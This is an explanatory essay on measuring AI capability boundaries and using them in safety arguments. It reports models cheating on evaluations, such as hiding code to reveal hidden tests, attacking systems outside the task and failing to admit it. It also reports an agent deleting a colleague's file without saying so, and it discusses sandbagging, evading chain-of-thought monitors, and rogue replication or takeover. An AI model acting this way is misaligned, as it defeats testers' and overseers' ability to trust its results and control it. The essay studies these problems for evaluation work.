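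How the horizon is defined can also change how fast it appears to grow. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Both rates reflect the same improvement in the models. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so when a model's curve of success rate against task length shifts up slightly, it meets the human curve at a much longer task length. If the human curve is about 72% as steep as the models', this alone produces the difference between the two doubling times.

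Forecasts are much less reliable than the past trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's results. The curves fit about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. The note for METR gives an example from an AI Futures Project forecasting model, in which changing the setting for how quickly growth speeds up can move the arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

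## Whether the measured boundary is the real one

A model that fails a task in a test may still be able to do it. GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong when it had to answer with only the integer, but it would probably get it right with room to write out the steps. A success without cheating does prove that a system can do the task under the conditions of the test, so most measured boundaries are lower limits. They rise when someone finds a better way to use the same model, which researchers call elicitation.

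### What a calculator changes

With a calculator, an agent's multiplication boundary can become unlimited, but only at some reliability levels. Suppose an agent uses its calculator for 99% of products and copies the result correctly 99.9% of the time. On products far too large for it to work out alone, it succeeds about 98.9% of the time, whether the factors have six digits or sixty. Its 95% boundary is therefore limited only by the length of the numbers it can write down. Its 99% boundary still lies close to the point where its own arithmetic breaks down, because beyond that point it gets the answer wrong whenever it skips the calculator.

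Sato suggests that a model might skip the call either to work out a small product itself or to leave room in its context window during a long job. Reading the result is also a weak point. Sato cites evidence that models become much less certain about the next token right after a tool returns its output, which looks unlike most of their training text.

Sato left tools out to study the model itself and because systems without tools are simpler to maintain. A company whose product includes a calculator needs a different measurement that covers how often the product uses the calculator when it should.

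The boundary measured with a calculator is that of the whole system, and the same is true when a developer has several copies of a model work together. According to R&D World, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an "ultra mode" that assigns parts of a job to additional agents. A score in that mode measures the combined performance of the agents and the software that coordinates them, so a customer who uses the model without that mode shouldn't expect the same result.

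The relevant boundary depends on how the measurement will be used. A customer needs to know the limit of the product as sold, but someone worried about misuse needs to know the limit of the best system anyone could build around the model. That limit is much harder to measure because someone may soon build a better system.

### Prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts

Small changes to the set-up can greatly change the measured boundary. In Sato's multiplication tests, one model's zero-error horizon ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, which METR chooses for each model from several options, including a simple loop called ReAct and the AI companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

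When METR replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it compared the two by measuring five models in each on the original 2025 tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria, minutes | 50% horizon in Inspect, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

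GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and scaffold suited them slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did a third better in Inspect, but that could be due to chance. On the larger 2026 suite, o3's horizon was almost the same in both, at 116 and 119 minutes. So changing from one general-purpose set-up to another didn't matter much. A scaffold designed for one kind of task can make a much bigger difference. MAKER, for example, completed a million-move Tower of Hanoi.

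Developers know best how to get good results from their own models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up Codex, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards that could interrupt a task.

Another way to raise the boundary is to let the system try again. Of the tasks that take people around two hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and sometimes solved another third. If a user could run each task six times and recognise a good result, the agent would solve about two thirds of them instead of half. Given the steepness of GPT-5's success curve, that would roughly double its 50% horizon. But a user who can't tell a good result from a bad one gains almost nothing, because they can't pick the right answer out of the six.

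### How much the tester spends

Written reasoning probably moves the boundary more than any choice of prompt. In the running-total experiments, DeepSeek-V3 could add at most six numbers without written reasoning, while GPT-5 could add over 2,000 with it. These are different models, so reasoning doesn't account for the whole difference. Reasoning uses tokens, which cost money, so the boundary depends partly on how much the tester will spend.

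Output limits created false boundaries in some of the puzzle studies, and the same can happen with software tasks. After its runs, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. A more informative test would run the same tasks at several budgets. If the success rate stops rising as the budget grows, something else is limiting the system. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the measured boundary is only the largest task the system can handle within that budget.

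The token budget can even change which model scores higher. Suppose model A solves 50% of a set of tasks with 100,000 tokens per task and 52% with a million, while model B solves 40% and 70%. A would rank first at the smaller budget and B at the larger one.

METR researchers suspect that real models do differ in this way. Their evidence starts from OpenAI's data on base models, which have finished pretraining (the stage in which they learn to predict text) but not the training that follows. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on code that OpenAI had set aside. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

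Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows broad capability scores accelerating at about the same time, as we would expect if better prediction translated directly into ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes an explanation that three METR researchers suggested on December 5, 2026. They think that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when log-perplexity barely changes. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indexes, so the scores reflect both kinds of improvement.

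This could explain the whole discrepancy only if OpenAI's gains from using tokens well slowed just as its base models began improving faster, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its research reports. Testing several models at several budgets would settle the matter much more directly.

### Further training

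Further training can also raise a model's boundary. Techkoll reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased models' capabilities while hardly changing how well they predict text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this effect for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good base models, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75%. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction, mainly training done after the base model. Ivanov compared different models released at different times, not one model before and after training, and cautions that the figure may not apply to closed models.

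This matters most for open models, because other people can keep training them after release. A boundary measured on release day may be too low for a version trained six months later.

### When cheating inflates the boundary

Cheating is the main reason a measured boundary can be too high. METR defines cheating to include exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

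METR's standard rule is to score a run with cheating as a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule made an enormous difference:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks of some length honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. Its success rate at that length is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 60% if the tester counts it as success and 50% if the tester discards those runs. The 50% boundary could then lie below, above or at that length, respectively. Cheating matters most on long tasks because there are so few of them.

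The standard rule of counting cheating runs as failures is sensible, since an answer obtained by cheating is no evidence of ability. But it isn't evidence of inability either, because the model might have solved the task honestly had the shortcut been unavailable. If reviewers caught all the cheating, 11.3 hours is therefore a cautious estimate. Discarding the runs avoids counting them either way, but it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

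METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

This problem extends beyond one model. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs from early 2026 on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the recorded successes illegitimate. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs.

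The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests, in which models must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all five models tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). These rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, and they are minimums because the language model that searched the records could miss some.

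One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. A broken task can lower a model's measured boundary, and it may also push the model towards cheating.

Asking models whether they cheated didn't work well. They often failed to acknowledge it, and less than half the time they described it as wrong. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people read the records before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no published figures inflated by cheating it had missed.

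Some cheating is less obvious than an attack on the test system. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. The answer is correct, so a program that checks only the answer will count it as a success.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports some of the other results from the same test, including the two highest rates in the table.

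| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates can't be used to correct a time horizon. A rate of 62.8% doesn't mean that 62.8% of a model's successes on METR's tasks would be false, because the tasks are different and Gray Swan's definition is broader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. That is bad behaviour, but it has little to do with inflated test scores. The rates are more useful as a guide to how carefully a tester needs to check a model's successes.

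A low cheating rate is reassuring only if the test catches most of the cheating. METR warned in June that it might become more worried if future models showed far less of this behaviour, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan's results don't show that this has happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a low rate alone can't rule it out.

### Telling "cannot" from "does not"

A low cheating rate could also mean that a model can't find the shortcuts. That is unlikely for the strongest models, and AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempts to cheat. Whenever a model doesn't do something in a test, it may have been unable to. A separate estimate of its capabilities helps to check this, because if the model has every ability the task requires, its failure must have another explanation.

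Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They test the component abilities one at a time, predict the score the model would get by using them fully, and compare this with its actual score:

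goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

Each score is an average over many runs, and the random score comes from choosing actions at random. A result of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, 0 means it did no better than chance, and anything above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

In the simplest task, the model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. Two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average. With five blocks and perfect measurements, the average would be 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but reaches only 16.5. It has gained 1.5 cm over the random average when it could have gained 2, so its goal-directedness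 is 75%. Comparing it with a perfect builder would give 60%, but that score would combine poor measuring with a failure to use the measuring ability it has.

To get the predicted score, the researchers:

1. Ask the model, as a separate task, to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. Take the true heights of a set of blocks and add one of those errors to each.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height.
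4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

A second task gives the model the heights and asks it to arrange the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. The researchers separately test how many arrangements the model can think of, how accurately it works out their heights and whether it picks the best one. In a third task the model also has to build the towers, while a random action replaces the one it chose 20% of the time and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

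Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Several used their abilities fully when they only had to choose an arrangement of blocks, but most did not when they had to measure the blocks first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and their shortfall could be due to chance.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, more than any block's true height.

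Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it scored well below the prediction. A tester who only tells a model to try harder may therefore still measure a boundary that is too low.

Whether the shortfall amounts to a lack of effort is less clear. The models' written reasoning shows that they nearly always knew how to combine the steps, and the researchers also ruled out longer prompts as the cause. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, models made more mistakes on the first 24 steps when 24 more followed, so models can evidently become less accurate at a step when it is part of a larger task. That could explain mistakes in building a tower, but it's a poor explanation for taking fewer measurements. Training that rewards short answers and quick completion, which Everitt and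 colleagues mention, seems a more likely cause.

The results are from early 2025, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about current agents, but a tester could apply its method to them. If an agent fails a ten-hour software job but can do each part of the job separately, a better scaffold or a larger budget might well raise the agent's boundary. If it can't do one of the essential parts, the tester should work on that part first.

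The method can still underestimate a model, because the model may not show its full ability on the component tests either. A model that stops measuring too early in the separate measuring task will get a low predicted score, which will make it look more goal-directed than it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also notes the risk that a model might underperform on purpose during an evaluation. Both its measured abilities and its measured boundary would then be too low.

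## Use in safety evaluation and safety policy

If a test understates what an AI system can do, a user who relies on the test misses out on some work the system could have done. The same mistake is far more serious when the test is meant to show that the system is too weak to cause a disaster. These two uses of the test also need different reliability levels.

### Choosing the reliability level

Suppose a job takes a person two hours, and an undetected mistake would take 200 hours to fix. Delegating the job to an AI system without checking the result saves two hours each time but adds an average of 200(1 − p) hours of fixing mistakes, where p is the system's success rate. It therefore saves time overall only if p is above 99%. If the person can check the result in 15 minutes and redo the job when it is wrong, delegating saves time whenever p is above 12.5%.

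A high score on general tests doesn't guarantee that a system is reliable enough to delegate work to. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index.

Someone assessing danger wants to know what harm a system could do, and even a system with a low success rate may do harm, because an attacker who loses little by failing will keep trying. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

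But retries are often not independent. If the 5% means that the system always succeeds against one target in 20 and never against the others, trying the same target 20 times still gives only a 5% chance of success. METR found a milder form of this in GPT-5's repeated runs. An attacker who instead tries 20 different targets has about a 64% chance of at least one success again. Defenders can also make retries less useful. If each failed attempt has a 20% chance of permanently locking the attacker out, the chance of success within 20 attempts falls to about 21%.

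### The argument from inability

Evaluators can't safely test whether an AI system would cause a catastrophe. They can try to show that it couldn't, by arguing that:

1. Causing the harm requires completing tasks of at least size D.
2. The system's capability boundary is below D.
3. The test drew out the system's full ability.
4. The gap between the boundary and D is large enough to cover measurement error and any progress before the next test.

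If all four premises are true, it doesn't matter whether the system, or a person using it, wants to cause the harm.

METR made an argument of this kind for GPT-5 in August 2025 and again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. It considered two developments that could lead to AI systems taking control from people. One was AI making AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise setting off a very rapid increase in capabilities. The other was rogue replication, in which a system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people and avoids being shut down.

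METR concluded that incremental development beyond GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, was very unlikely to bring about either danger. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, which was a factor of about 1.5 on METR's chart at the time. The conclusion therefore covered models with horizons up to about 3 hours and 20 minutes. METR later noted that this definition was somewhat circular, because it assumed a limit on future models' capability in order to predict that capability. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead asked what OpenAI could develop in the next six months.

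That model's horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR projected it forward in three steps:

1. It redrew its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons for the model and growth rates for OpenAI's models.
2. It started each projection 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house before the release.
3. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date.

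This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other reasonable projections were below 20 hours, so METR used 20 hours as its upper bound. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger, but didn't say what horizon would be long enough. The 20-hour figure is therefore less informative than an estimate of D.

### How large the harmful task has to be

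METR gave practical reasons for putting D above 20 hours. Making researchers ten times faster would require automating nearly all their engineering work, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Agents did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and some that could solve hour-long programming tasks made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. A system trying to replicate itself would also have to evade police and fraud investigators through long, complicated operations.

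These reasons are plausible for a system working alone, but a person could do the parts that the system can't, or divide the job among many agents. A large speed-up could also happen well before full automation. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had missed this possibility in its overall argument.

Other harms may not require a large task. An agent that does thousands of small jobs inside an AI company could sabotage one of them in a few minutes, so a 20-hour bound provides no reassurance about this kind of harm. METR left most forms of sabotage out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment, though it acknowledged that they could make a takeover harder to prevent.

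### Whether the boundary is below it

The boundary also depends on the reliability level. Extended to longer tasks, METR's curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max predicts a success rate of about 15% at 20 hours and a 5% horizon of more than 80 hours. If the chance of failure per minute were constant instead, the same 50% horizon would imply a success rate of only 0.6% at 20 hours and a 5% horizon of under 12 hours. Estimates at low reliability levels therefore depend on the assumed curve as much as estimates at high levels do.

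METR had little direct evidence on such long tasks. It tried the model on a stargazing guide and a text-based adventure game, two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each (three of the five were by an early version). But a model with a 15% success rate would fail all ten attempts about one time in five if the attempts were independent.

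A 50% horizon may still be reasonable for the two dangers METR had in mind, an AI system automating research with little supervision and one surviving people's attempts to shut it down, because both require a long run of successes. It would be the wrong choice for a network break-in, where one success is enough.

### Whether the test drew out full ability

METR checked whether its procedure had made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look weaker than it was. Several of the checks changed the result:

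| Treatment | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Without seven tasks that METR judged faulty | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | About 5 h 15 min |
| OpenAI's own Codex scaffold (preliminary) | Under 1 hour |

The first change is biased upwards because METR looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed. Counting cheating as success is also too generous. A larger token budget probably wouldn't have helped much, because the model gained little beyond 5 million of the 32 million tokens it had per attempt.

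Deliberate underperformance was harder to rule out, since the model could probably tell that it was in a METR test. METR used GPT-5 and human reviewers to look for signs of underperformance in the written reasoning from 81 runs. They found none, though the GPT-5 monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR also noted that the model's score matched the trend and OpenAI's expectations. This match is good evidence against a sudden attempt to hide abilities, but if earlier models had underperformed by a similar amount, the trend would also be too low.

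Part of the argument depended on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true without verifying them. OpenAI told METR that it hadn't suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the use of a similar checklist for GPT-5. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR reported that it hadn't changed any conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

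### How large the margin has to be

The required margin has to cover both error and growth. If h is the measured horizon, e is the factor by which it could be too low, m is the number of months to cover and d is the doubling time in months, the argument needs

D > h × e × 2^(m/d)

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h × e was 5 hours and 50 minutes at the top of the interval. The period from 60 days before the release to April 2026 is about seven months. The right-hand side is therefore just under 20 hours with a doubling time of four months, in line with METR's upper bound, and about 29 hours with a doubling time of three months.

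The result also depends on the starting point. After removing the faulty tasks and counting cheating as success, METR got an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours and judged that this "still seems far from concerning". That may be true of the model it tested, but a horizon that doubles every four months would grow from 17.4 to about 58 hours in seven months. Starting from 17.4 hours is too pessimistic because it includes cheating, but the calculation shows that a comfortable margin can disappear quickly.

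Because growth is exponential, a safety margin of a given ratio lasts a fixed amount of time. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold margin lasts about seven months, with no allowance for measurement error. An inability argument should therefore have an expiry date. It should also cover the company's most capable internal model, which may be months ahead of the one it sells.

The test suite must also be able to measure the horizons of stronger models. METR combined the best result on each task from all its agents, as if a single agent had achieved them, and got a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. This combined agent was unrealistically good, so it would have been difficult to use the suite to show that a much stronger model was still below 20 hours.

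### How later models compare

The margin shrank within months. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of 12 hours, already close to the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI by April. Cotra gives a wide interval for this measurement, most of it above 20 hours, so it couldn't support the claim METR had made for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The two results come from different task suites. METR's estimates were 11% higher for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55% higher for GPT-5 on the larger January suite. If the 20-hour bound rose by a similar percentage, it would be between 22 and 31 hours.

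In May, METR began to consider measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the suite could no longer show that a strong model's horizon was below 20 hours. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November on harder tasks is above METR's stated bound but within the adjusted range.

METR had argued only that a 20-hour horizon was too low to be dangerous, so a model with a 27-hour horizon isn't necessarily dangerous. But the 2025 argument no longer covers the best models. A new argument would need a larger D, reasons for choosing it, and tests that can measure horizons that long.

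### Task size without written reasoning

Evaluators also measure how large a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Developers often look for dangerous plans in a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. If a model can do only very small tasks without a chain of thought, any complicated plan should leave traces there that a monitor can read. This is another inability argument, in which D is the amount of reasoning a harmful plan requires and the boundary is the largest task the model can do without written reasoning.

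In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made such a measurement using fairly easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models was doubling about every nine months. The number of minutes is approximate because Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long people would take to solve the problems.

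A 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended the method to 43 benchmarks in several fields. The horizon without a chain of thought ("no-CoT") grew about half as fast as the one Kwa and colleagues measured for software agents, doubling every 246 to 387 days, depending on the field. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning. Some questions tested recall of facts, so memorised answers may have raised the estimates.

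The slower growth is good news for monitoring, but it may not last. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their base models predict text better, or after some changes to their architecture. The rate at which OpenAI's base models improve at prediction recently jumped, so a trend fitted to older models could now underestimate the growth.

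draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, therefore asks all the leading companies to publish how this horizon changes as their base models improve. OpenAI has already done so. For safety purposes, it would help to publish horizons at low success rates as well. A model with a 50% horizon of a few minutes will sometimes complete a longer piece of reasoning without writing it down, and a monitor that reads only the text would miss it.

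### When a system solves the hardest test

Saturation removes the second premise of the inability argument, and cybersecurity tests provide an example. The UK's AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of AISI's networks from start to finish, though that network was small and weakly defended.

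By December, models had solved AISI's hardest cyber range. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI reported that both OpenAI models compromised the simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the models did original security research to find one. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on this range.

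The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, no defenders were responding to the attack, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team could be considerably harder to break into. These differences limit what the result proves about particular attacks, but they don't support the old argument that the models lack the skills.

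Because the models succeeded in every run, the range also can't measure how far their abilities extend beyond it. They might be barely good enough for this network or able to handle one ten times as complex. Finding the exact success rate would take many more runs, but the exact rate matters little for assessing danger. The median cost per run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Even if only one attempt in 20 worked against a real target, at the same cost per attempt, an attacker would pay about $3,400 per success.

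AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Once a model has this ability, the case for safety has to rest on something else, such as safeguards against misuse, limits on who can use the model, or better defences.

### From task size to the pace of progress

Tests of research ability had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous levels of research automation. The company then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Surveys like this are a weak substitute for a test. In its review of the February risk report, METR concluded that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had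 shown that people judge such effects poorly.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, includes a threshold based on the pace of progress instead of the size of a task. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating that research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

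Measuring pace requires a scale that doesn't run out. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind that index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not the D of the inability argument) and σ is the logistic curve. This is the Rasch formula applied to whole benchmarks, with an added term, α, that lets scores rise more sharply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. Testers run some models on both an easier and a harder benchmark, which puts the two on the same scale, so they can add harder benchmarks as models solve the old ones. In the 2025 data, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year.

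*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining progress at Anthropic. The team had access to internal performance data, figures on computing power and staffing, and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

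Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A single jump with Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate, could explain the data from released models alone. An outside tester with access only to those models could therefore easily miss an acceleration.

The evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August, the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk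 Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

Mowshowitz gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for METR's estimate. With that much uncertainty, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03, and a company that waits until it is sure the value has passed 2 will act late. A policy could avoid this by requiring precautions as soon as the upper part of the interval passes 2, though that would sometimes trigger them too early.

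The scale adds another uncertainty. Stretching only the upper part of the index changes the ratio between two growth rates, although moving its zero point or changing its units does not. Suppose a model's capability rises from 0 to 1 in the first year and from 1 to 3 in the second, so the pace appears to double. If the step from 1 to 3 is worth only 1.2 of the earlier units, progress sped up by 20%. The benchmarks rank the models, but the assumed logistic curve largely determines the size of the gaps between them. The index also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, the kind on which Epoch AI found acceleration.

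Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder still. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but the public can't examine the reasons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, and it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

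Doubling the pace of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up in research labour. Cotra reasons that progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms may have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find gives roughly ten times.

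Cotra calls this very uncertain, but METR treated a tenfold speed-up as a danger sign in its 2025 reports. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, though such surveys have known problems, so this isn't strong confirmation.

A controlled experiment would provide better evidence. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them up to eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This method can compare models even when neither could do the whole task alone. However, the pilot covers only one task with an easily measured goal, and it compares the two models with each other instead of with unaided work.

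Anthropic has also examined loss, another name for a base model's log-perplexity, as a way to set the pace of AI development. Measuring loss doesn't require timing people on tasks or creating ever longer ones, and an agent can't distort the result by cheating on a task. But training after the base model stage can add so much ability that a company could keep to an agreed schedule for loss while its models became able to complete much larger tasks.
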